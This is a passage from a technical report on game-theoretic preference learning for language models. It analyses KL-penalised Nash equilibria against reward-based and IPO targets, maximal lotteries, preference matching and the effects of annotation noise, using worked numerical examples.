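- a: 0.5 × 0.4374 + 0.8 × 0.1962 + 0.4 × 0.3664 = 0.5222
- b: 0.2 × 0.4374 + 0.5 × 0.1962 + 0.7 × 0.3664 = 0.4421
- c: 0.6 × 0.4374 + 0.3 × 0.1962 + 0.5 × 0.3664 = 0.5045.

The reference is uniform, so we can set all its logits to zero. Under the condition, the equilibrium logits are then these win rates divided by 0.1. Converting them to probabilities should reproduce π*.

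| Response | Win rate against π* | Logit | exp(logit) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5222 | 5.222 | 185.3 | 0.437 |
| b | 0.4421 | 4.421 | 83.1 | 0.196 |
| c | 0.5045 | 5.045 | 155.2 | 0.366 |

The last column agrees with π* to three decimals. Responses a and c are more likely than under the reference, and b is less likely. The threshold for gaining probability is 0.495 here, since KL(π*||π_ref) is about 0.05.

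Because the reference is uniform, this equilibrium is also a logit equilibrium in McKelvey and Palfrey's original sense. Researchers who study games outside preference learning often start from the entropy form, in which each player maximises expected return plus weighted entropy. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) defines the equilibrium this way, and *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) computes it for zero-sum games.

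The penalised equilibrium answers a most often, whereas the Nash equilibrium of the unpenalised game, (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), answers c most often. A policy that always answers a would beat the penalised equilibrium 52.2% of the time.

### How well a rival can do

A player at the Nash equilibrium of the unpenalised game wins at least half the time against any opponent. At the penalised equilibrium π*, the guarantee applies to the payoff including penalties, V(π*, π′), which is at least 1/2 for every rival π′, as Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) evaluates other policies by how far their penalised payoff against an opponent falls below 1/2.

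The formula for individual win rates shows what this means for a rival's actual win rate. Averaging (Pπ*)_y over a rival π′ gives π′'s win rate against π*. On the other side, the average of log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) over π′ is KL(π′||π_ref) − KL(π′||π*). The rival's win rate is therefore exactly

1/2 + β [KL(π′||π_ref) − KL(π*||π_ref)] − β KL(π′||π*).

The last term can only lower the win rate, so π′ wins at most

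1/2 + β [KL(π′||π_ref) − KL(π*||π_ref)].

Every other policy that stays at least as close to the reference as π* wins less than half the time against π*. The target can therefore be described without penalties, as the Nash equilibrium of the original game when neither player may diverge from the reference by more than π* does.

In the three-response example, a rival that always gives response a has a divergence of 1.099 from the reference, compared with about 0.050 for π*. The bound on this rival's win rate is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.049, or 60.5%. Its actual win rate is 52.2%. The bound is higher because it omits the term β KL(π′||π*), which is about 0.083.

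Taking the reference itself as the rival gives a useful special case. Its divergence from itself is zero, so π* beats it with probability

1/2 + β [KL(π*||π_ref) + KL(π_ref||π*)].

Training to the equilibrium therefore improves on the reference policy unless the two are the same, but the improvement can be small. In the example, π* beats the uniform reference only 51.0% of the time, while always answering a would beat it 56.7% of the time. However, always answering a loses to c. The equilibrium policy has a smaller advantage over the reference in exchange for being harder for other opponents to beat.

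The bound is less useful against rivals that concentrate on responses that are rare under the reference. If the reference gives a response a probability of one in a million, a rival that always gives that response has a divergence of 13.8 from the reference. At β = 0.1 the bound exceeds 1, and so rules nothing out, unless π* is very far from the reference. One of the main drawbacks of the penalty is how much a penalised policy can lose to such rivals.

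### Very large and very small penalties

The condition for pairs also explains what happens as β changes. Win rates differ by at most 1, so no log-odds can move by more than 1/β. As β goes to infinity, the equilibrium therefore approaches the reference policy. For large β the change is approximately

π*(y) ≈ π_ref(y) [1 + ((Pπ_ref)_y − 1/2)/β].

When the opponent is close to the reference, its own adjustments hardly matter, so each probability changes approximately in proportion to how far the response's win rate against the reference is from one half. In the example with β = 1, this approximation puts the probability of response a at 0.356, which is correct to three decimals.

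The guarantee implies that any limit of the equilibria as β goes to zero is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A rival's divergence from the reference is at most log(1/m), where m is the smallest positive probability that the reference gives to any response. (Responses with probability zero under the reference aren't part of the game.) A rival's win rate against π* is therefore at most 1/2 + β log(1/m), which approaches 1/2 as β goes to zero. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) similarly proves that, in two-player games, an equilibrium of the penalised game is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original one, with an error proportional to the penalty weight.

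If the original game has several Nash equilibria, the penalty also selects among them. Let ν be any one of them. Since ν never loses more than half the time, its win rate against π* is at least 1/2. The exact formula for a rival's win rate then requires

KL(π*||π_ref) + KL(ν||π*) ≤ KL(ν||π_ref).

At every β, π* is therefore at least as close to π_ref as any Nash policy. This remains true in the limit, where π* becomes a Nash policy, so the limit must be a Nash policy with the smallest divergence from π_ref. There is only one such policy, because the Nash policies form a convex set and the divergence is strictly convex. If two different Nash policies tied for the smallest divergence, a mixture of them would be a Nash policy with a smaller divergence.

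Suppose judges are indifferent between a and b but prefer each of them to c 80% of the time. Any mixture of a and b is then a Nash equilibrium. The penalised equilibrium keeps a and b at their reference odds for every β, because they have equal win rates against every opponent. If the reference is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the odds of a to b are 3 to 1, and the limit is (0.75, 0.25, 0).

In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reach the same policy without a penalty. They prove that if some Nash equilibrium gives every response positive probability, their algorithm converges to the Nash policy with the smallest divergence from its starting policy. If it starts from a uniform policy, it reaches the Nash equilibrium with the highest entropy.

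The three-response example has only one Nash equilibrium, so the limit doesn't depend on the reference. The path to it from a uniform reference is less direct than one might expect.

| β | π*(a) | π*(b) | π*(c) | Divergence from reference | Highest win rate of any rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (limit) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 56.7% |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.324 | 0.001 | 56.4% |
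| 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.050 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.352 | 0.161 | 0.487 | 0.086 | 50.3% |
| zero (limit) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.087 | 50.0% |

As β falls, the probability of response a rises from one third to about 0.44, then returns to one third. When the penalty is strong, the opponent is close to uniform, and a has the highest win rate against a uniform opponent. When the penalty is weaker, the opponent uses a often enough that c, which usually beats a, becomes the better choice. The most likely response therefore changes from a to c between β = 0.1 and β = 0.01, even though the judges' preferences stay the same.

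## How the equilibrium differs from reward-based targets

Most preference training scores each response by a fitted reward or by its win rate against a fixed opponent, so its target policy differs from this equilibrium. Like the equilibrium, these targets add the scores divided by β to the reference logits, so only the scores differ.

| Target | Logits, up to a constant | What the score depends on |
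|---|---|---|
| Reward-based training | θ_ref + r/β | The response alone |
| Identity preference optimisation (IPO) | θ_ref + Pμ/β | A fixed opponent μ |
| Quantal response equilibrium | θ_ref + Pπ*/β | The policy itself |

Reward-based training maximises the average reward minus β KL(π||π_ref). The substitution that gave a player's best response in the game also solves this problem, with r in place of the win rates. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed IPO, which replaces the reward with a win rate. The opponent μ is usually the policy that wrote the answers the annotators compared. For any two responses, the IPO policy satisfies

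log(π(y)/π(y′)) = log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) + [(Pμ)_y − (Pμ)_y′]/β,

and the IPO training loss fits this equation to the data. It is the pairwise equilibrium condition with μ in place of π*. The right-hand side doesn't contain π, so there is no fixed point to find.

In the running example, with a uniform reference, a uniform μ and β = 0.1, IPO gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 57.6%, 21.2% and 21.2%, while the equilibrium gives them 43.7%, 19.6% and 36.6%. IPO gives b and c the same probability because they do equally well against a uniform opponent. The equilibrium gives c nearly twice the probability of b because c usually beats a, the equilibrium policy's most common response. As β approaches zero, the probability IPO gives a approaches 1, while the equilibrium policy remains mixed.

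### What a fitted reward recovers

No reward can reproduce the cycle in the example, but training will still produce a reward. In the best Bradley–Terry fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, b and c get the same score, and a's predicted win rate against each must be 60%. The reward gap between a and the other two is therefore log 1.5, or about 0.41. The fitted model predicts 60% for a over b, 60% for a over c and 50% for b over c, whereas the true figures are 80%, 40% and 70%.

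*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fitted Bradley–Terry model is the one closest to the true preferences in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. These weights can change the order of the rewards. For example, if annotators compare a with c ten times as often as the other pairs, c gets the highest reward. The equilibrium depends only on the preference matrix P, although annotators still have to compare each pair often enough to estimate its entry.

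Ranking options by their average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward always ranks responses in this order, with the average taken over the distribution that supplies the candidates for comparison. Reward-based training and IPO therefore favour the same responses when μ is that distribution, but they differ in how strongly they favour them. At β = 0.1, reward-based training gives answer *a* 96.6% of the time. β must rise to 0.4 to bring this down to 57.9%, close to IPO's figure, because a win probability near one half changes by only a quarter as much as the reward. The same β therefore has different effects under the two targets.

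Averages also depend on which candidates happen to be in the pool. Suppose the pool contains three identical copies of c, and annotators compare all pairs equally often. The average win rates become 50% for a, 56% for b and 48% for each copy of c, so b now gets the highest reward even though nobody's preferences have changed. The Nash equilibrium still gives a third to a, a sixth to b and a half to the copies of c together. The penalised equilibrium is unaffected too, provided the copies share the reference probability that c had before. (The reward would be equally stable if the copies together appeared in comparisons only as often as c used to.)

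### When the game and the reward agree

The game's payoffs sometimes have a structure that makes the opponent irrelevant. Let u(y,y′) be the payoff to response y against y′, and suppose that

u(y,y′) = f(y) + g(y′).

Averaging g(y′) over the opponent's policy gives the same constant for every y. The equilibrium logits are then θ_ref + f/β, as in reward-based training with reward f. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) uses this fact to compare the two targets.

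Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′), the sum of a term in y and a term in y′. A game whose payoffs are log-odds therefore has exactly the reward-based policy as its equilibrium. The usual preference game uses win probabilities as payoffs, and σ(r(y) − r(y′)) doesn't split into such a sum. For small reward gaps it is close to 1/2 + (r(y) − r(y′))/4, so the equilibrium at penalty weight β is close to the reward-based policy at 4β. At a gap of 0.5, the approximation gives a win probability of 62.5%, against a true value of 62.2%, but at a gap of 3 it gives an impossible 125%.

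Koriyama and Liang measure non-additivity by the largest error, over all pairs of responses, that remains after choosing the best possible f and g. When u(y,y′) = −u(y′,y), as with win probabilities minus one half, there is a simple check. For any three responses, add the payoffs around the triangle:

u(x,y) + u(y,z) + u(z,x).

An additive payoff makes this sum zero. If Δ is the largest absolute value of the sum over all triples, the measure lies between Δ/3 and Δ.

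In the running example, the sum is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the measure is 0.2. The payoffs split into two parts. In the additive part, a has an advantage of 0.1 over both b and c. The other part, which a reward cannot represent, is a pure game of rock-paper-scissors with margins of 0.2.

For nearly additive payoffs, Koriyama and Liang derive a correction to the reward-based policy. Take each response's win rate against the reference as its reward, and call the resulting policy π_f. This is the IPO policy with the reference as its opponent. Then

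π*(y) ≈ π_f(y) [1 + e(y)/β],

where e(y) is the average payoff of y against π_f in the leftover, non-additive part of the game. The error shrinks faster than the non-additivity divided by β.

At β = 1 in the example, π_f is (0.356, 0.322, 0.322). It plays a slightly more often than b or c, which helps c and hurts b in the rock-paper-scissors part. The corrected policy is (0.356, 0.320, 0.324), which matches the equilibrium to three decimals. At β = 0.1 the correction fails, reducing b to 5.8% when its equilibrium probability is 19.6%. Whether a reward is a good substitute for the game therefore depends on both β and how cyclic the preferences are.

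### Is the opponent too strong?

Koriyama and Liang also object to the game itself. An equilibrium policy is designed to do well against a worst-case opponent, and they doubt that this pessimism is appropriate for training a generative model. People who use a chatbot aren't trying to find the answer that beats it. In the running example, always answering *a* beats the reference more often than the equilibrium policy does, so a developer who cares only about improving on the reference should prefer *a*.

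An alternative target comes from repeatedly revising an answer. Each revision replaces the current answer x with an answer y drawn with probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y,x)/β), so answers preferred to x become more likely. After many revisions, the distribution of answers converges to a single policy, which is the new target. This policy agrees with the equilibrium to first order when payoffs are nearly additive.

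The benefit shows in an example with three annotators whose rankings form a Condorcet cycle. The equilibrium policy is uniform, so an annotator who keeps sampling until a favourite answer appears needs three samples on average. Moving each time to the answer most preferred to the current one takes only two. This is a good argument for letting a model revise its answers, but a weaker one for the new target, because the long-run policy these moves produce in this example is also uniform. The revision process needs fewer samples because it uses the current answer to choose the next, which a developer could also do after training to the equilibrium.

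The two targets differ in the report's running example. At β = 0.1, the chain settles at about (0.39, 0.29, 0.32), and a rival who always answers a beats it 55.5% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the equilibrium. With a penalty close to zero, the chain cycles from a to c to b and back to a, so it gives each response a probability of one third, no matter how lopsided the individual contests are. The equilibrium's pessimism gives some protection against rivals, which matters most when a developer doesn't know what the model's answers will compete with.

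### Strong and weak preferences

Rewards can be arbitrarily large, but a win probability can't exceed 1. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives an example where this difference changes the outcome. Several agents train their own models while observing one another. One agent, with a quarter of the influence, gives response y₀ a reward 6 higher than y₁. Two others, with three quarters of the influence between them, give y₁ a reward 1 higher than y₀.

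Adding up rewards favours y₀, by 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 to 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Adding up win probabilities favours y₁ instead. With a reward gap of 6, the first agent prefers y₀ 99.8% of the time, almost 0.5 above an even chance. The other agents prefer y₁ 73% of the time, or 0.23 above an even chance. Weighted by 0.25 and 0.75, these margins come to about 0.125 for y₀ and 0.17 for y₁. Raising the first agent's gap from 6 to 600 would barely change the totals, because 99.8% is already close to 100%.

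Whether y₁ is the right answer depends on what the rewards mean. If y₀ spares a quarter of users a serious harm and y₁ is slightly more pleasant for everyone else, choosing y₁ seems wrong. But if people can report rewards of any size, someone who exaggerates can override everyone else's preferences. A bounded payoff prevents this.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a more technical reason for bounding payoffs. If every recorded comparison favours y over y′, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is infinite, and the trained policy never gives the response y′, however large β is. A few labels can easily all favour y even when the true preference for it is only 80%. With win probabilities as payoffs, the log-odds between two responses can move by at most 1/β, so the penalty still works. The problem is worst for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a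 separate reward model. In practice, separate reward models tend to underfit such extreme data, which keeps their rewards finite.

Log-odds can also increase by the same amount for very different improvements in win probability. Raising the probability from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%.

Like the game, however, ordinary reward training can lose the intensity of preferences. Suppose a developer pools comparisons from Vojnović's agents in proportion to their influence. The pooled data favour y₁ over y₀ 54.9% of the time, so a single Bradley–Terry reward fitted to them also ranks y₁ higher. The pooled data no longer contain the reward of 6. Vojnović's first rule can use that reward only because each agent has a separate reward.

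Halpern and colleagues point out that pooled comparisons can't identify average welfare unless choice probabilities are linear in reward gaps. An even split between two answers may come from people who are indifferent or from two opposed groups with strong preferences. Asking each annotator for two comparisons, or for the best of three answers, can reveal more under suitable assumptions. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

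When only comparisons are available, the Nash policy does relatively well in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang for people whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and who choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with precision η. When η is large and each person supplies one comparison, every rule has some population for which the best policy earns about η/2 times the rule's average reward. The Nash policy's worst case is no worse than this. Reward-based training without a KL penalty can do about twice as badly, and possibly worse. With a KL penalty, the Nash guarantee still holds against every policy that stays at least as close to the reference. These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that the Nash policy gives higher average reward on a typical prompt.

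### Maximal lotteries

As β approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash policy of the original game, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for this limit as a target for language models. If one response beats every other by a majority, making it a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always chooses it.

Two further properties single out maximal lotteries among all rules that turn preferences into probabilities:

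- **Population-consistency:** if two groups of people would each accept the same lottery, the combined population accepts it too.
- **Composition-consistency:** if people rank a set of similar responses as a block, what happens inside the block doesn't affect the block's total probability, and the rule divides that total as it would if the block were the whole set.

Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency because a policy that never loses more than half the time under either group's preference matrix also never does under a weighted average of the two. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proved that only maximal lotteries satisfy both population-consistency and composition-consistency. The paper suggests that this may settle the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet, since maximal lotteries satisfy Condorcet's criterion as well as population-consistency,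 the characteristic strength of Borda's rule. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026), no non-probabilistic rule satisfies population-consistency together with even a weaker requirement about clones.

The penalised equilibrium has only some of these properties. If the same policy satisfies the equilibrium condition for two groups, with the same β and reference, it also satisfies the condition for the combined population, because that condition is an average of the two groups' equations. But the penalised equilibrium doesn't give a Condorcet winner probability 1, and it isn't composition-consistent. Two answers in the same block differ in win rate only against opponents from that block. If the block has total probability m, those opponents are a share m of the total, so the differences in win rate shrink by a factor of m and the penalty acts within the block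 as if its weight were β/m.

The advantage of these failures is that the penalised equilibrium is less sensitive than a maximal lottery to tiny differences in preference. Suppose people prefer a rewording to the original answer 50.1% of the time, and the two do equally well against everything else. A maximal lottery gives the original zero probability. At β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium changes the odds between them by at most 1%.

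A maximal lottery can also favour an answer that narrowly beats each alternative over one with a higher average win rate. Suppose a beats b and c 51% of the time each, and b beats c 90% of the time. The maximal lottery puts all its probability on a, although b wins 63% of the time against a uniform opponent and a wins 51%. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium gives a, b and c probabilities of about 45%, 50% and 5%. The large margin of b over c affects this equilibrium because c still has some probability.

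The unpenalised game keeps these properties under many changes to its payoffs. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace each win probability t with Ψ(t) and assume no exact ties. The game then selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists if and only if Ψ(t) is below Ψ(1/2) for t below one half and at least Ψ(1/2) for t above it. If Ψ meets this condition, is continuous and satisfies Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2), the policy uses only responses from the smallest group whose members all beat every outsider.

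Both the identity and the log-odds meet these requirements. With log-odds payoffs, the Nash policy in the running example changes only slightly, from (0.333, 0.167, 0.500) to (0.321, 0.154, 0.525). A developer can therefore keep unbounded payoffs and still handle cycles, but must accept the overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe.

### Matching the shares of opinion

One might instead want a model's answers to reflect how opinion is divided, so that if 70% of people prefer y to y′, the model answers y 70% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) calls this preference matching. For more than two responses, it defines the target as π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)), where r is the Bradley–Terry reward.

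None of the other targets does this in general. For two responses and a uniform reference, the probabilities of answering y are:

| People who prefer y | Reward-based, β = 0.1 | Equilibrium, β = 0.1 | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 59.9% | 52.5% | 100% |
| 70% | 99.98% | 88.1% | 100% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 98.2% | 100% |

The equilibrium matches a 70% share at β = 0.236, but a 90% share requires β = 0.182, so no single penalty weight matches both. Reward-based training matches every share when β = 1 and the reference is uniform. With any other reference, the KL penalty biases the result toward the reference. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with an entropy bonus, which doesn't use a reference policy. For real text, they restrict the bonus to responses that resemble natural language, since a uniform distribution over all strings would be mostly gibberish. In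 their experiments, this reduced the divergence between the trained policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

Shi and colleagues prove that, in games without a penalty, no smooth payoff function can guarantee a unique Nash equilibrium that matches a reward-based target, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. With log-odds payoffs, a uniform reference and β = 1, Koriyama and Liang's additive case gives exactly π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)), but the uniform reference is again the obstacle in practice.

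Matching also satisfies fewer users. If 70% of users want y and the rest want y′, always answering y satisfies 70% of them. The equilibrium at β = 0.1 satisfies 65%, and matching, which gives y 70% of the time, satisfies 58%. Matching makes more sense when the distribution is useful. Xiao and colleagues mention a restaurant chain that is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know how many customers want each. Matching makes little sense when the 70/30 split comes from annotators' mistakes about a question with a correct answer, since the model would then give the wrong answer 30% of the time.

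## What noisy comparisons do to the equilibrium

Suppose a dataset contains ten comparisons of the same two answers, and seven favour the first. It may be that 70% of people prefer it, or that 80% do and some annotators clicked the wrong button. People could also be evenly split and the result due to chance, since a fair coin comes up heads at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time. Researchers use "noise" for disagreement, wrong labels and sampling error, but the three affect the equilibrium in different ways.

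### Disagreement and error

Disagreement between people is part of P. If 70% of people prefer y to y′, then P(y,y′) = 0.7 is the correct entry, and discarding the minority's votes would change the game. Sampling error shrinks as a developer collects more comparisons, but wrong labels still make the recorded frequency converge to a wrong value.

Estimates of how much noise is error vary widely. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagree on over 30% of examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of these cases. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) reports that more than 20% of labels in preference datasets may be noisy. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the second counts some honest dissent as error or covers worse datasets.

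The matrix P also depends on whom the developer asks. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that the two groups disagree a lot about individual items, though a ranking of only a few models can hide this. Few datasets allow such a check. PRISM has one participant per conversation, and HelpSteer2 omits annotator identities. More comparisons by crowdworkers improve the estimate of the crowdworkers' P, but the developer may want the experts' P instead.

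### One comparison estimates a win rate

The equilibrium condition, θ = θ_ref + Pπ/β, uses the preference matrix only through the win rates Pπ. Estimating a win rate doesn't require knowing the matrix. Draw an opponent's response y″ from π, ask a randomly chosen annotator to compare it with y, and record 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. The expected result is

Σ π(y″) P(y,y″) = (Pπ)_y,

which is exactly the win rate in the condition. The choice of opponent, the choice of annotator and the annotator's own inconsistency all average out. This works because the condition is linear in P. Targets that depend on nonlinear functions of P, such as many measures of risk, generally lack this property.

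For each pair of responses, Zhou and colleagues' training loss squares the gap between the policy's current log-odds and the log-odds that the equilibrium condition requires. Their sampled version replaces the two win rates in the condition with two yes-or-no verdicts against the same opponent response. The gradient of the squared gap is linear in those verdicts, so the gradient's expected value stays the same. The average loss rises by an amount that doesn't depend on the policy being trained.

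Single verdicts are still very rough estimates. In the earlier two-response example with p = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the log-odds should move by 2. The difference between two verdicts is −1, 0 or 1, so one pair gives an estimated move of −10, 0 or 10. Training has to average over many pairs, and with a fixed step size the policy ends up fluctuating near the equilibrium.

A game whose payoffs are log-odds doesn't have this advantage. The estimated log-odds are plus or minus infinity after a single verdict, or after several that all agree. Adding half a vote to each side keeps the estimate finite but biases it. With one comparison, the estimate is then log 3 or −log 3, which averages 0.66 at p = 0.8, less than half the true value of 1.39. No estimate from a fixed number of comparisons is unbiased, because the expected value of any function of n verdicts is a polynomial in p, and log-odds are not a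 polynomial in p.

Another difficulty is that verdicts against randomly drawn opponents can be used to estimate only y's overall win rate, not the average of its log-odds against each opponent. Suppose y beats one opponent 99% of the time and another 50% of the time, and each is equally likely to be drawn. The log-odds of y's overall win rate, 74.5%, are 1.07, but the average of its log-odds against the two opponents is 2.30.

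Reward models avoid some of these problems. The logistic loss used to fit a Bradley–Terry reward also has a gradient that is linear in the label, so single verdicts give an unbiased gradient. Fitting the reward this way treats log-odds as differences in reward, which makes it possible to combine evidence from different pairs.

### Uniform label errors act like a larger penalty

Suppose the recorded label is the opposite of the annotator's actual preference with probability ε, independently for each comparison and at the same rate for every pair. The recorded frequency of y beating y′ is then

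P̃(y,y′) = (1 − ε)P(y,y′) + ε(1 − P(y,y′)) = (1 − 2ε)P(y,y′) + ε.

Every win rate changes in the same way: P̃π = (1 − 2ε)Pπ + ε. The added ε is the same for every response, so it disappears into the constant in the equilibrium condition:

θ = θ_ref + (1 − 2ε)Pπ/β + C.

This is the condition for the original preferences with penalty weight β/(1 − 2ε). So for any ε below one half, training on the mislabelled data leads to an equilibrium of the true game, but with a stronger penalty.

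With p = 0.7, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the equilibrium gives y a probability of σ(2), or 0.88. If 20% of labels are wrong, the recorded preference for y is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The log-odds become (0.62 − 0.5)/0.1 = 1.2, so the probability of y falls to 0.77. Keeping p at 0.7 and replacing β with β/(1 − 2ε) = 0.167 gives the same log-odds, 0.2/0.167 = 1.2. In the three-response example, the same error rate changes the equilibrium from (0.437, 0.196, 0.366) to about (0.429, 0.236, 0.334).

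When ε is below 0.5, the Nash equilibrium of the unpenalised game doesn't change. A recorded win rate is above one half exactly when the true one is, so a policy that no response beats under P̃ is also unbeaten under P. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above that they reverse every preference.

A developer who knows ε can undo its effect on the penalised equilibrium by training with penalty weight β(1 − 2ε). In the example this means 0.06 instead of 0.1. Direct preference optimisation has a similar correction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

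[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε),

and suggests that error rates of 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise. Ignoring errors in that range would raise the effective penalty weight by between 11% and 67%.

Correcting for errors also magnifies sampling error. At p = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, estimating the true preference to a given accuracy takes about three times as many comparisons as with clean labels. The developer also can't estimate ε from the data without further assumptions, because a recorded preference of 62% could be a true 70% with 20% errors or a true 62% with none.

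Uniform errors distort rewards in a more complicated way. With ε = 0.2, a 70% preference becomes 62%, which reduces its log-odds by about 42%, from 0.85 to 0.49. A 99% preference becomes 79.4%, which reduces its log-odds by about 71%, from 4.60 to 1.35. No single change to the penalty weight can undo both reductions.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, therefore propose fitting rewards with a loss function ℓ for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant. Flipping labels at rate ε then multiplies the expected loss by 1 − 2ε and adds a constant, so the same reward function minimises it with or without the errors. The same cancellation protects the Nash equilibrium. Their guarantee covers the ranking of responses, which is enough for the trained policy to earn a higher true reward than the reference policy, but it doesn't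 cover the size of the gaps between rewards.

### When errors depend on the answers

The label-flip result requires every pair to have the same error rate. Errors that depend only on an answer's position are relatively easy to handle. Suppose annotators wrongly reject the better answer 10% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. If developers randomise the order, each pair has an error rate of 20%, and the result applies. Nishimori and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for reward models, in which randomly swapping positions replaces unequal error rates with their average.

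Some errors depend on the answer rather than its position. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. Randomising the order doesn't remove that bias, because the annotator picks GPT-4's answer in either position.

One-sided errors can reverse a preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, but annotators who prefer the short answer record the opposite 30% of the time, while those who prefer the long one make no mistakes. The recorded preference for the short answer is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. With a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the short answer's equilibrium probability falls from 73% to 31%. The Nash equilibrium switches from always giving the short answer to always giving the long one. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests training methods on similar errors, in which label flips depend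 on length and favour shorter answers.

Errors can also shift the equilibrium without reversing any preference. In the running example, suppose annotators find a and b hard to compare and mislabel that pair 40% of the time, but make no errors on the other pairs. The recorded preference for a over b falls from 80% to 56%, so the cycle remains, but the Nash equilibrium moves from (0.33, 0.17, 0.50) to (0.56, 0.28, 0.17) because c's weight depends on the margin between a and b. In the true game, a player who always answers a would beat the new policy 56.7% of the time.

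*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tries to estimate such errors by modelling the chance of a flip as a function of the content and the relation between the two responses. It assumes that people's real preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that flips come from external factors. These assumptions help separate errors from preferences, but they could lead a developer to treat a real cycle in preferences, or a minority's honest view, as a mistake to correct.

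### How far an estimation error can move the policy

Even with perfect labels, a developer has only an estimate P̂ of the true matrix. Suppose no entry is wrong by more than δ. Let E = P̂ − P be the matrix of errors, and let π̂ and π* be the penalised equilibria for P̂ and P. Subtracting one equilibrium condition from the other gives

β(θ̂ − θ*) = P̂(π̂ − π*) + Eπ* + constant.

As in the proof that the equilibrium is unique, multiply each entry by π̂(y) − π*(y) and add up over all responses. The constant drops out, and so does (π̂ − π*)ᵀP̂(π̂ − π*), provided that opposite entries of P̂ add up to 1. This leaves

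β[KL(π̂||π*) + KL(π*||π̂)] = (π̂ − π*)ᵀEπ*.

Let D be the total absolute difference between the policies, Σ |π̂(y) − π*(y)|, which ranges from 0 to 2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about divergences, says that each divergence is at least D²/2. The left side is therefore at least βD². Each entry of Eπ* is an average of errors of size at most δ, so the right side is at most δD. Dividing by βD gives

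D ≤ δ/β.

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) proves this bound for two-player zero-sum games with a KL penalty, where the combined change in the two players' policies is at most twice the error divided by β. This version makes explicit that only errors in the win rates against the true equilibrium policy π* matter, so large errors in comparisons between two responses that π* almost never gives have little effect.

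The Nash equilibrium has no such guarantee. With two responses, it always gives y′ when p = 0.49 and always gives y when p = 0.51, so D = 2, its largest possible value. At β = 0.1, with a uniform reference, the penalised equilibrium gives y with probability 47.5% when p = 0.49 and 52.5% when p = 0.51, so D is only 0.1. Distinguishing p = 0.51 from an even split with 95% confidence takes nearly 10,000 comparisons of that one pair.

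A penalty also makes the equilibrium in the running example more stable. Suppose 12 of the 25 people who compare c with a prefer c, so the estimate is 48% instead of 60%. The estimated Nash equilibrium is then always to answer a, and D is 1.33. At β = 0.1, the penalised equilibrium moves from (0.437, 0.196, 0.366) to about (0.602, 0.116, 0.282), so D is 0.33. In the true game, the best rival beats this penalised policy 53.7% of the time and beats the policy that always answers a 60% of the time.

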